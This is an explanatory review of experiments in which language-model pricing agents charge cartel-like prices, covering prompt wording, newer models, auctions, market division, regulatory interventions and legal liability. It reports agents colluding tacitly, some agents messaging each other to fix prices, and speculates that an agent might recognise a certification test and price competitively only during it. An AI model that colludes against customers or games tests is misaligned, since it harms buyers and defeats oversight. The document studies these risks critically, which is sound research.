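Keppo and colleagues next gave one firm a Q-learning program. They trained pairs of these programs until their pricing rules stopped changing, then put one trained program in a market with a patient DeepSeek agent for 1,000 periods. In ten runs the program's pricing rule was fixed, and in another ten it continued to learn. None of the 20 runs settled. They report a price 2 per cent above the competitive level with the fixed program and 8 per cent above it with the learning one, and conclude that mixing the two kinds of algorithm disrupts collusion entirely.

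The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The paper reports an average price for runs that settled, but for runs that did not, it reports the lower of the two sellers' prices in period 1,000, averaged over the runs. The Q-learning figure is this lower price, so the average of both sellers' prices must have been at least as high. It may have been much higher, because the Q-learning program often jumped between prices. Even the lower price was 8 per cent above the competitive level, slightly more than the 7 per cent average for the agents with unequal data. Yet the paper classes collusion as low for the Q-learning pair and medium for the pair with unequal data.

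Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learning programs can't interpret the signals that a language model sends through its prices. But Calvano and colleagues found that trained Q-learning programs also do badly at first when paired with unfamiliar Q-learning programs. To show that the language model matters, an experiment would also need to pair Q-learning programs that had trained separately. Q-learning is also slow, and the runs were too short to show what the pair would eventually do.

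Customers can face high prices even in a market that never settles. In Lee's markets with four GPT-5-nano sellers, none of the 20 runs settled, and the average price was 2.62, far above even the joint-monopoly price.

Bichler and colleagues tested language-model agents against several standard learning algorithms, again with identical products. The language-model agents earned more, partly because the standard algorithms experiment heavily at first and charge too much while they learn. The language-model agents adapt faster and undercut them. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's observed price to calculate what each possible price would have earned.

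Field data on mixed markets are limited. As Lee reports, Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose in two-station markets after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Keppo and colleagues see this as a sign that collusion may require similar algorithms. However, the comparison is based on whether stations had pricing software, not on whether they used different kinds.

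### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 22 per cent for two agents, and conclude that five sellers fail to collude. But they measure every price against 1.47, which is the competitive price only for two sellers. Adding sellers lowers the competitive price, because each firm has more rivals to lose customers to, and raises the joint-monopoly price, because with more products available fewer customers buy nothing.

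The table uses the correct benchmarks for each market. Lee gives 1.33 and 2.05 for four sellers, and the other benchmarks follow from the same demand function. The last column shows the discount factor needed to sustain the joint-monopoly price under grim trigger.

| Sellers | Price in the experiment | Competitive price | Joint-monopoly price | Price above competitive level | Discount factor needed |
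|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.62 |

Three sellers charged almost exactly their joint-monopoly price, so they colluded more successfully than two. Five sellers still charged about 15 per cent more than the competitive price, so it is hard to say they failed to collude. That figure may be too low, because those runs did not settle and the paper again reports the lowest price in period 1,000.

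Collusion seems to weaken beyond three sellers. Four sellers priced about the same percentage above their competitive price as two sellers did, but they covered only 42 per cent of the gap between the competitive and joint-monopoly prices, compared with 73 per cent for two sellers. Five sellers covered about 26 per cent.

In theory, the discount factor of 0.95 in the prompts is high enough to sustain collusion even with five sellers, which requires only 0.62. The required discount factor rises with the number of sellers because a price cut wins customers from more rivals, while each seller's share of the monopoly profit shrinks. The agents in the larger markets could therefore have sustained much higher prices than they reached, and they probably failed to coordinate on one.

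Larger markets also took longer to settle, with an increase from 195 periods for two sellers to 542 for four. Part of that increase comes from the definition of settling, which applies to every pair of prices in the market. Two sellers form one pair and five form ten, so a single agent that keeps experimenting can stop a large market from counting as settled.

Agents using some other models still earn high profits with four sellers. In Lee's single-model markets, four Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and four Gemini agents captured 72 per cent. If all four DeepSeek agents in Keppo and colleagues' market had charged the average price of 1.63, they would have captured about 57 per cent.

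## Do the findings hold for newer models and other markets?

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, at its "high" reasoning setting. They ran 21 markets of 300 periods each. Over the last 50 periods, prices averaged 1.79 and profits averaged 27.19 per firm, which gives a profit gain index of 0.43. The median price was 1.72, and the median profit was 29.19, which corresponds to an index of 0.60.

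Fish and colleagues describe the average price and average profit as about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. That is roughly right for profit, but the average price of 1.79 is 70 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. If both firms charged 1.79, each would earn about 32.5, far more than the GPT-5.2 agents earned on average. Prices must therefore have varied widely, either between markets or between the two firms in a market. Some pairs probably charged more than the monopoly price, since the mean price is above the median price and the mean profit is below the median profit. Tran and Yu's GPT-5.2 runs also gave uneven results.

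The agents using GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4, still charged supracompetitive prices but profited less from them. The GPT-4 agents with P1 earned close to the monopoly profit. Even the GPT-4 agents with P2 earned more than the GPT-5.2 agents (28.6 per firm), while charging lower prices.

This check used only P1, so it cannot show whether rewording the prefix still changes prices. The best evidence on that is still Garra's replication with DeepSeek-V3.1, in which P1 again led to higher prices than P2 (p = 0.00006). In the runs with a cost of 1 (seven per prefix), prices averaged 1.730 under P1 and 1.398 under P2. Only one of the 21 P1 runs ended above the joint-monopoly price, which GPT-4 had exceeded more often.

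Garra chose DeepSeek-V3.1 partly because GPT-4 was too expensive, and the whole project cost about $100. The earlier DeepSeek-V3 failed the single-seller test. Two versions of a model can differ in whether they can price competently, which is a reason to be careful about generalising from any one of them.

### Ten times as many periods

In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues found that prices eventually fell to the competitive level in runs of 3,000 periods instead of 300. They tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in eight runs each, using the P1 wording and the standard two-firm market. They published the study on the blog of their employer, the economics consultancy Keystone, shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025.

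The o3-mini agents reached the competitive price within 500 to 700 periods. GPT-4o took longer, and in some runs it had not reached that price by the end. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that more capable models react faster to their rivals and so compete away high prices sooner.

But they changed the model and the length of the runs at the same time. A 300-period run with o3-mini would have stopped well before prices reached the competitive level, and might have looked like another case of algorithmic collusion. We don't know what GPT-5.2 or GPT-4 would have done by period 700. Most of the experiments with high prices were short, so this is a serious gap in the evidence.

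The slow decline in prices with o3-mini also fits better with the explanation that prices were high because the agents had not tried enough lower prices. They would then gradually discover that undercutting is profitable, whereas agents that kept prices up because they expected retaliation would have no particular reason to lower them after several hundred periods.

The study is small, and the post shows price paths as graphs, without average prices or margins of error. GPT-4o found the best price in only 33 per cent of the single-seller runs, so it would not have qualified for the two-seller experiment by the standard of Fish and colleagues. That figure is also impossible with the eight single-seller runs per model that the post describes. The o3-mini agents found the best price in every single-seller run, so their result deserves more weight.

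Even if high prices are temporary, they may last long enough to matter. For a shop that changes its prices once a day, 500 to 700 periods is 16 to 23 months. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that prices could stay inflated for a while in industries that adjust them less often.

### Comparing many models

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison so far in *EconEvals*. They tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025 and turned the two-firm pricing experiment into what they call a litmus test, a standard task that measures a tendency instead of a skill. Each litmus test produces three scores: where the model falls between two conflicting aims (here collusion and competition), how consistent its choices are, and how well it performs when the same task has a single clear goal.

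The last two scores help distinguish a real tendency to charge supracompetitive prices from erratic or incompetent pricing. Newer models generally did better on both, so incompetence is becoming a less convincing explanation for high prices. Several companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, showed the tendency to varying degrees.

*EconEvals* also has a litmus test for patience, which uses single questions and involves no market. The researchers repeated it with 36 variants of the prompt and found that the wording had little effect on the score. Deng and colleagues had earlier found that language models bargaining over a deal behave as if they had "some kind of internal discount factors". Perhaps a model already has some degree of patience that a passing phrase does not change. That would fit the failure of P3 to lower prices. The litmus test is weaker evidence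 about a prompt that sets the discount factor to 0, because that is a new instruction and not a small change of wording.

Lee's October 2026 comparison of four cheap models shows that some agents can keep prices high without working through a rival's likely response in writing each time. Lee set reasoning to the lowest level each supplier allows, and the models' replies averaged only 73 to 112 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The reply format put the price first, followed by the plan and the insight, so an agent wrote its price before anything else in that period, although it could read its notes from the period before. Markets with four Claude or four Gemini sellers still captured more than 70 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

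### Identical products

Each firm's loyal customers are only part of the reason for high prices in the standard market. The October 2026 study by Bichler and colleagues shows how much customers can lose even when both firms sell the same product and neither has loyal customers.

With agents modelled on those of Fish and colleagues, customers received 15 per cent of the total surplus, the value that buyers and sellers gain from trading. With the cheaper design, which works from summaries, customers received 95 per cent.

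Bichler and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a later model than GPT-5.2, with and without reasoning. The price ceiling in this market is 0.36, and the competitive range ends at about 0.126. They paired an agent that had the full market record with one that had a summary, and both could see each other's prices. Without reasoning, both agents charged 0.36 in almost every period and shared the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the market price was still 0.34 in the last 100 periods, but the agent with the full record took 96 per cent of the profit. When two reasoning agents both had the full record, the price reached 0.29, and they repeatedly undercut each other and then restored the high price.

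Reasoning seems to have made these agents quicker to take customers from each other, which is some evidence that more capable models compete harder. But prices stayed well above the competitive range. Each of these results comes from a single run of 300 periods, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

In the same study, the language model was exploited by "coin betting", one of the algorithms that learn from the rival's observed price. Coin betting stayed one or two price steps below the language model's high price and took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 periods. The language model adapted, as Fish and colleagues had thought plausible, but only after about 200 periods, when it abandoned its high price and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19.

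The language model had no such trouble with a much simpler opponent. Bichler and colleagues paired it with a rule that raises its price by one step after any sale and lowers it by one step otherwise. From period 3 on, the model matched the rule's price exactly. Each tie split the customers, which counted as a sale, so the rule raised its price again. By period 21 both prices were at the ceiling. The rule contained no discount factor and nothing about price wars. Evidently, one seller did not need to be patient for prices to be high here, as long as its reactions were easy to predict.

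### Auctions

Bidders in an auction collude by keeping their bids low. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in a repeated first-price auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. The item was worth the same amount, $v$, to both bidders in every round, and a random draw settled ties. In a single round, competition should push both bids up to $v$ and leave no profit.

The two prefixes, A1 and A2, told agents to maximise profit "in the long run" and to explore risky or aggressive strategies. They differed only in one clause, which in A1 reminded the agent that lower bids mean lower payments and thus higher profits when it wins, and in A2 that higher bids make it more likely to win. Each prefix had 12 runs of 300 periods.

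Agents with A1 earned an average of $0.115v$ per round, and agents with A2 earned $0.006v$. The two bidders' gains come out of the auctioneer's revenue, so the auctioneer lost about 23 per cent of the item's value under A1 and about 1 per cent under A2. Each bidder could have earned at most $0.5v$ per round, by bidding almost nothing and winning half the time. The A1 agents therefore earned a little under a quarter of the possible gain from collusion.

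This comparison isolates the cause better than the one between P1 and P2, which differ in several ways at once. A1 contains the same invitation to explore as P2 and the same advice not to settle too early, yet agents given A1 bid well below the item's value. An invitation to explore is evidently not enough to restore competition in the auction. That makes it more likely that P2 lowered prices mainly through its reminder about undercutting, though agents might respond differently to the same words in a different market. The phrase about the long run was the same in A1 and A2, so it cannot explain the difference between their results.

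The auction would also be a good place to test patience. Suppose both agents always bid some amount $b$ below $v$. Each wins half the time and earns $(v-b)/2$ on average. An agent that bids a cent more wins for certain and earns almost $v-b$ once, after which, under grim trigger, both bid $v$ and earn nothing. The low bid survives if

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{(v-b)-(v-b)/2}{(v-b)-0}=\frac{1}{2}.$$

In the auction, the threshold discount factor is one half regardless of $b$, so every bid noticeably below $v$ becomes unsustainable as soon as $\delta$ drops below one half. In the pricing market, a seller with a discount factor below 0.39 can still sustain a somewhat lower price above the competitive level. An experimenter could test the auction prediction by stating discount factors of 0.4 and 0.6, since bids noticeably below $v$ should be sustainable only at 0.6. Fish and colleagues did not vary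 patience in their auctions.

### Dividing up the goods

Firms can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studied two firms that could each produce two goods. The firms chose how much of each good to produce, and a good's price fell as its total output $Q$ rose, according to $p=100-Q/2$. In the main setup, each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The agents had plans and insights files like those in the pricing experiment and did not know the game would end after 50 rounds.

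The table compares competition in both goods with a complete division, where each firm makes only its cheaper good and charges the monopoly price. The figures are calculations from the demand function. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid.

| | Competition | Complete division |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each good | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Profit per firm, both goods | 1,444 | 1,800 |
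| Consumer surplus per good | 1,344 | 900 |

In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only producer of one good. Consumer surplus was 73 per cent of the competitive level, close to the 67 per cent that complete division would give. Lin and colleagues tested six models, pairing each with itself. Many of the models divided the goods, but only a few also restricted output enough to harm buyers.

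Some specialisation is natural when costs differ, since a firm should sell more of what it makes more cheaply. But under competition the higher-cost producer would still supply about a third of each good. The agents also specialised when the two costs were 49 and 50, a difference too small to justify leaving a market.

Lin and colleagues note that agents never returned to a market they had left, although returning would have been profitable in the short run. They take this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation. Under the demand function, a firm that returned to its rival's good would gain about 200 in that round, then lose about 356 in every later round if competition resumed in both goods. Under grim trigger, a discount factor of 0.36 is enough to deter the firm from returning, about the same as in the pricing market.

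An agent might also stay out of a market because it has stopped experimenting. Once it stops selling a good, it gets no new information about what it could earn from it. Forcing a firm back into the abandoned market, much as Tran and Yu force price cuts, would help distinguish a lack of experimentation from fear of retaliation.

### When agents can send messages

The agents in the experiments above could not send messages. Agents that can send messages may collude explicitly. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs, published in 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It used Vending-Bench, a simulation in which language models run vending machines. The models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

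*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar result in more detail. Its simulated auctions had three buyers and three sellers, all language models, and lasted eight rounds. The agents' goal was to maximise profit over the whole session, and they could choose to message one another. Sellers proposed minimum prices, took turns winning, and in one case agreed to "set all asks at 63 next cycle".

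OpenAI's o3 then read the game logs and gave each agent a score out of 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. It was 62 per cent for o4-mini, 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

The quoted messages leave little doubt that sellers tried to fix prices, but the percentages are less reliable. The post does not compare o3's scores with a human reader's, and o3 was also one of the models tested. Some of what o3 marked as collusion was a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price, which is normal in a market. The prompt also told agents that their function was "solely as an execution algorithm" and that another system managed risk checks. An agent could reasonably read that as permission to leave legal questions to someone else.

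Messages help sellers settle on one high price. The five sellers in Keppo and colleagues' largest market probably failed to do this, and a single message might have been enough. In theory, messages do not change how patient a seller must be to keep to that price, because the temptation to undercut and the cost of a price war stay the same.

So results with a chat channel are not evidence that agents collude without one, and they provide little evidence about the effect of long-run instructions. They are still relevant to firms, because many commercial agents can send email or post messages, and an instruction to set prices does not by itself stop them from doing so.

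### Pricing tools already in use

Companies have begun to use this technology for real prices. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Alibaba's Xianyu, China's largest platform for second-hand goods. Bichler and colleagues add that software suppliers now offer templates for shop agents that can prepare price changes for a person to approve.

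These settings resemble the experiments to different degrees. A few airlines compete on a given route every day and can see each other's fares, so the conditions for tacit collusion are present. A private seller on Xianyu selling one used bicycle has no later sales to protect, so the theory of repeated games hardly applies. Prices could still move together if many such sellers followed the same model's advice, but patience would not be the cause.

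Another difference is that no human approves prices in the experiments, so the model's prices go straight to the market. A manager who reviews each change might lower prices by rejecting one of 2.31 that sells very little, or might keep them high by vetoing a cut the agent proposed.

Field studies have linked pricing software to higher prices, but those that Lee reviews concern conventional programs. Besides the work on German petrol stations, Lee cites Brown and MacKay, who found that all sellers' prices rise when only some adopt faster pricing technology, and Musolff, who found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues cite research on AI pricing more broadly by Adams and colleagues, who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted it. This can have causes other than collusion, such as better information about what customers will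 pay.

None of this measures collusion between language-model agents. A study modelled on the one of German petrol stations could compare markets where one seller had adopted such an agent with markets where all had. But researchers would also need to see the prompts to learn anything about the effect of instructions, and firms have a reason to keep those private. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients not to disclose any information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat the disclosure as communication with competitors.

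## Can instructions or market rules bring the prices down?

If one sentence in a prompt can raise prices, a different instruction might lower them. Researchers have tried telling agents not to collude and warning them about a regulator. They have also tried changing the market instead of the instructions, by charging firms for high prices or adding another seller.

### Telling agents not to collude

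Keppo and colleagues prompted their GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without specifying how. The average price for two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, which is well below the competitive price of 1.47 and barely above the unit cost of 1.

As in the short-sighted pairs without the instruction, each firm earns only about a tenth of the competitive profit and could earn far more by raising its price. Real firms also pay rent and wages, which the simulated market leaves out, and a 4 per cent margin would rarely cover them. The low prices would last only until a firm closed or a manager deleted the instruction.

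The instruction also removed the effect of patience. Patient, short-sighted and mixed pairs all ended between 1.03 and 1.05, whereas without the instruction their averages ranged from 1.05 to 2.31.

The exception was the pair in which only one agent could see its rival's past prices. That pair's average price fell from 2.09 to 1.44, just 2 per cent below the competitive price. Perhaps two agents undercut each other down to cost only if both can see what the other charges. An agent that sees only its own results may look for its most profitable price instead. Each condition had only five runs, so small differences could be due to chance, but the fall from 2.31 to 1.04 is far too large for that.

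A similar instruction had the opposite effect on a weaker model. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller relative of the model in Keppo and colleagues' main experiments. They told the agents to seek long-run profit but called it "imperative" to avoid both intentional and tacit collusion. Across 20 runs, the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90. The agents charged less, 1.78, when told outright to collude, though the difference between 1.78 and 1.90 could be due to chance.

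Average profit fell at the same time, from 27.4 to 24.4 per firm. If both firms had steadily charged 1.90, each would have earned 33.7, so their prices must have been erratic or far apart. Adding a description of how cartels work raised the average price further, to 2.07. Riemer and colleagues conclude that the extra text made the model price less rationally, and report that the same prompts work better with GPT-5.4.

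A written ban also failed in markets where firms choose quantities. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave agents a "constitution" that forbade collusion and market division, but according to Lee, it did not reduce collusion. One of the three models tested was GPT-5-mini, which had responded strongly in Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, so that response may not carry over to other markets.

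### A warning about a regulator

Garra tried a milder message with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding two sentences that said an antitrust regulator monitored the market and that sustained supracompetitive pricing "may trigger intervention or penalties". Garra changed nothing else and imposed no penalty. Garra also tested a real penalty and an additional seller, with seven runs for each prefix in each treatment. The table shows average prices over the last 50 periods.

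| Treatment | P1 price | P2 price | Competitive price | P1 runs above it | P2 runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Random entrant | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.39 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The warning, which mentioned a regulator, cut the P1 agents' markup over the competitive price by more than half, but prices in six of the seven markets stayed above the competitive level. With this model, replacing P1 with P2, which reminds the agent about undercutting, lowered prices by 0.33, more than twice as much as the warning did.

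The price gap between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant under the warning, but seven runs per prefix could easily be too few to detect a real difference. The gap narrowed partly because P2 prices rose.

Several differences may explain why the prompt worked much better for Keppo and colleagues than for Garra. One is the wording, since Garra warned the agents that someone was watching, while Keppo and colleagues asked them to stop. Riemer and colleagues also tested warnings, and their agents reacted mildly too. The average price fell from 1.67 to 1.62 when they told the agents that their behaviour would be monitored, and to 1.57 when they told them that their thoughts would be monitored as well.

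The model matters too, because instructions to avoid collusion lowered prices with GPT-5-mini but raised them with the small DeepSeek model. The studies also had different baselines. GPT-5-mini was already prone to extreme prices and started at 2.31, while Garra's P1 agents were only 0.26 above the competitive price. Testing the same two messages on the same models would show how much each difference contributes.

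### Making high prices less profitable

Garra's penalty takes away part of the profit from overcharging and leaves the prompt unchanged. The idea comes from a 2005 model by Joseph Harrington. Damages that grow with the overcharge give a cartel a reason to choose a lower price, while a fixed fine is the same whether the cartel charges 1.60 or 1.90.

In each period, the simulated regulator measures how far the average price $\bar p_t$ has moved from the competitive price towards the joint-monopoly price:

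$$z_t=\frac{\bar p_t-1.473}{1.925-1.473}.$$

From period 25 on, it uses this index to set a probability of detection,

$$\phi_t=0.02+0.8\,\max(0,\bar z_t-0.2)+0.5\,\max(0,z_t-z_{t-1}),$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average of the index over the last 25 periods. The probability cannot exceed 1. It starts from a background risk of 2 per cent and rises when prices stay high or suddenly increase.

The regulator also keeps a running total of damages for each firm. The firm's overcharge in a period is the amount by which its price exceeds 1.473, multiplied by the units it sells. The total $X_t$ keeps 90 per cent of its previous value and adds 15 per cent of the new overcharge $h_t$:

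$$X_t=0.9\,X_{t-1}+0.15\,h_t.$$

Each period, the program subtracts a penalty equal to the expected damages, $\phi_t X_t$, from the firm's profit instead of occasionally drawing a large random fine.

If both firms hold the joint-monopoly price, the probability of detection settles at 0.66 and the total at 24.7, so each firm pays 16.3 per period on average. It keeps 17.4 of its 33.75, less than the 22.3 it would earn under competition.

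More moderate collusion still pays, since each firm keeps about 26.9 after the penalty if both charge 1.65. The P1 agents nevertheless charged 1.51 on average, so the penalty lowered their prices by more than its size alone would justify.

The agents may have priced this low because they did not know about the penalty. They saw only the reduced profits, and Garra's keyword search of their plans found no clear sign that any agent had inferred that a regulator existed. An agent in this position sees only that high prices no longer earn the profits they once did. Unlike the warning's effect, the penalty's effect does not depend on how the agent interprets a sentence about the law.

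The penalty reduced the gap between P1 and P2 from 0.33 to 0.08, which is no longer statistically significant. But average prices probably differed widely between markets. The P1 agents were still losing 4.7 per cent of their gross profit to the penalty in the last 50 periods, whereas a steady price of 1.51 would cost them only about 0.2 per cent. Some markets must have had much higher or still unstable prices, while others were below the competitive level.

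Other attempts at enforcement had mixed results. Riemer and colleagues had a language model act as a "warden" that fined the sellers, but the average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64. In *Institutional AI*, a monitoring system penalised agents for suspicious conduct and told them each round whether they were clear, under review or penalised. Lee reports that this reduced collusion, unlike the written ban. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which features of a penalty make it work.

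The main obstacle to using the formula outside the laboratory is that the regulator must know the competitive price. Riemer and colleagues point out that nobody knows the demand function in a real market, so nobody can measure collusive profits exactly. Costs also change. If the cost of a unit in this market rose from 1 to 1.20, the competitive price would rise to about 1.65. A regulator still using the old competitive price would judge two honest competitors to be almost 40 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and would penalise them.

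### A seller that ignores its rivals

Garra's random entrant is a third firm with a similar product. In each period, it draws a price between about 1.43 and 1.52, whatever the others charge. Its entry changes the market for the two language-model agents, lowering their competitive benchmark price from 1.47 to 1.39 and their joint-monopoly benchmark price from 1.92 to 1.56.

The P1 agents' average price fell from 1.730 to 1.325, and no run under either prefix ended above the new competitive price. These prices are slightly below the most profitable level, but the mistake loses much less profit than GPT-5-mini's. A firm that raised its price from 1.325 to its best level would increase its profit by less than 2 per cent.

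The entrant leaves the two agents little to gain from collusion. In the original market, moving from the competitive to the joint-monopoly price raises each firm's profit by 51 per cent. With the entrant, the same move raises profit by only about 12 per cent, from 13.9 to 15.6, because customers who dislike the higher price can buy from the third seller.

The agents' plans also mentioned price wars less often when there was an entrant. Garra found 160 sentences about price wars in the 14 runs with an entrant, or about 11 per run. The 1,610 sentences without any intervention appear to come from 42 runs, or about 38 per run. The rate was almost the same with the warning, at 36 per run, and higher with the penalty, at 48. Garra compares the raw totals instead and concludes that all three interventions reduced price-war language.

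Adding more sellers may not be enough to bring prices down. Prices rose when Keppo and colleagues added a third patient DeepSeek agent to their market. Garra's entrant differs because it never follows a price increase. Its price range also matters, since a seller that ignores its rivals but often charges very high prices can lead a learning algorithm to raise its own.

A regulator cannot easily arrange such a competitor, because someone would have to run a real business and commit to a price close to a competitive level that nobody can observe. Policies that make entry easier are more realistic, but new firms would choose their own prices and might use the same language models as everyone else.

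### Could a regulator enforce rules about prompts?

Rules about prompts would be much cheaper than a new competitor, but as Keppo and colleagues note, firms have little reason to follow them. For two firms using the patient DeepSeek agents from their study, an instruction that restored competition would cut each firm's profit by almost a third. Prompts are also private and easy to edit, so a firm could show an inspector one version and run another. Keppo and colleagues consider monitoring and verification impractical at present.

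A regulator would struggle to write a list of forbidden phrases, even with access to every prompt. P1 includes a warning not to undermine profitability, and Fish and colleagues gave their bidders a reminder about lower payments. Any employer might write either of these, so a list that banned them would also ban ordinary business advice.

The list would also catch harmless wording. Riemer and colleagues tried a prompt that urged the agent to cooperate with its competitor, raise prices together and avoid a price war. This prompt looks far more suspicious than P1, but the average price was 1.66, about the same as with their ordinary profit prompt.

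A rule could instead require certain wording, such as an instruction to maximise only the current period's profit. But short-sighted prompts led to competitive prices only with Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek agents, not with GPT-5-mini, so the regulator would have to test the wording on each model and again after each update. A firm could also weaken the required wording by surrounding it with other text.

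Reading the agents' reasoning might not reveal much either. Riemer and colleagues identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to reasoning that had led to higher or lower profits for both sellers. When they strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model reasoned, the average price ranged from 1.49 to 1.77, depending on the adjustment. Yet when a language model read the reasoning and judged whether the agent was colluding, its average estimate stayed between 32 and 34 per cent.

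The lowest of those prices is almost exactly the competitive price, so this method did not overcorrect as the anti-collusion prompt did. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a closed model does not have, and a firm that runs an open model could switch the adjustment off.

Riemer and colleagues propose certifying agents by their behaviour. A tester would put an agent in simulated markets where the competitive price is known and check that it prices near that level against many kinds of rivals. The certificate would cover a fixed prompt template, and any later change to the prompt or model would void it. This would remove the need to judge the wording of instructions, but someone would still have to check that firms use the certified version. An agent might also recognise the test and price competitively only during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars limited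 their emissions during official tests.

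## Who is responsible when an agent told only to seek long-run profit prices like a cartel?

Under current law in the United States and the European Union, probably nobody is responsible, provided that each firm set up its agent without dealing with the others. Both systems punish firms for coordinating, but a high price that two firms reach separately is generally lawful, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

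The American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech to an antitrust conference in May 2026, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, repeated the Supreme Court's position that the section requires a "meeting of the minds". In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but they need not agree on any terms.

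In Goodwin's podcast *Could AI Agents Upend Antitrust?*, the antitrust lawyer Arman Oruc uses petrol stations to illustrate where American law draws the line. An owner who sees a rival charging $5.50 a gallon and copies the price does nothing wrong, nor does a third owner who copies them both. But an owner who shouts across the street to ask whether the rival will stick to $5.50 has broken the law, even though drivers pay the same price in both cases. One reason to draw the line there is that a court can order firms to stop talking, but could hardly order them to ignore each other's prices.

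Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents are on the lawful side of this line. They exchanged no messages and saw only each other's posted prices. Economists may call the result collusion, but a prosecutor would need more than that. How much the prompt would help the prosecutor depends on the case.

### An instruction to collude

Cases are easiest to prosecute when people agree on prices and then use software to carry out the agreement. Two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and set their pricing software accordingly. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod £163,371, as the law firm Bristows recounts, and US prosecutors obtained a $20,000 fine against David Topkins in a similar case. If such sellers used a language model today and prompted it never to undercut the other firm, the prompt would be good evidence that they had carried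 out their agreement.

The prompt would be weaker evidence if the firms had had no contact. If one seller writes "collude with your rivals", that proves what the seller wanted, but a prosecutor using Section 1 would still have to show that another firm had accepted. Even two sellers who independently wrote the same sentence would not have made an agreement.

If the agent can send messages, it may obtain that acceptance itself. Glad thinks the firm could not then blame the software, because intent depends on whether people "knowingly used a system to do what you could not lawfully do directly". He cites a 2023 article by Asil and Wollmann, who conclude that criminal liability is probable when an AI tool communicates with a competitor's pricing manager. The necessary intent is harder to attribute to anyone if an agent told only to seek profit contacts a rival's agent and no employee at either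 firm knows.

According to the law firm A&O Shearman, no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, because the Topkins case ended in a plea deal. Evidence should be plentiful, though. Glad points out that every query to a pricing assistant leaves a log, and that engineers, data scientists and account managers may all know how the system works. Any of them could report it for a reward. The Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower $1 million in January 2026, in a case about online car auctions.

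### An instruction to seek long-run profit

A prosecutor would need to prove the same agreement here, and the prompt would be almost no help as evidence, because every firm seeks long-run profit. A company that spends money on research or on a reputation for good service gives up profit now for profit later, and nobody finds that suspicious. If the instruction itself were the offence, a firm could comply only by telling its agent to be short-sighted or to pursue something other than profit.

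This objection is legally sound, and the experiments support it. P1 and P2 both contained the phrase but led to different prices, so the phrase would be a poor sign of guilt even if the law let courts treat it as one.

More colourful wording can also mislead. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two agents running on Google's Gemini choose how much to produce of two goods. One prompt told them to dominate the market and use aggressive tactics, and the other asked for efficient production. A lawyer would probably have worried more about the aggressive prompt, but the agents given it had only partly divided the goods between them by round 5, while those given the other prompt had divided them completely by round 2. Each test lasted only ten rounds, and the paper reports no prices, so buyers may not have been worse off.

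Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who does not want to fix prices and asks the model beforehand whether it might collude. When they asked ChatGPT this question in October 2024, it answered that it would not help them collude and that setting prices in collaboration with competitors is illegal in many places. Several merchants could receive the same assurance, let the model set their prices in good faith, and end up with prices like those in the experiments.

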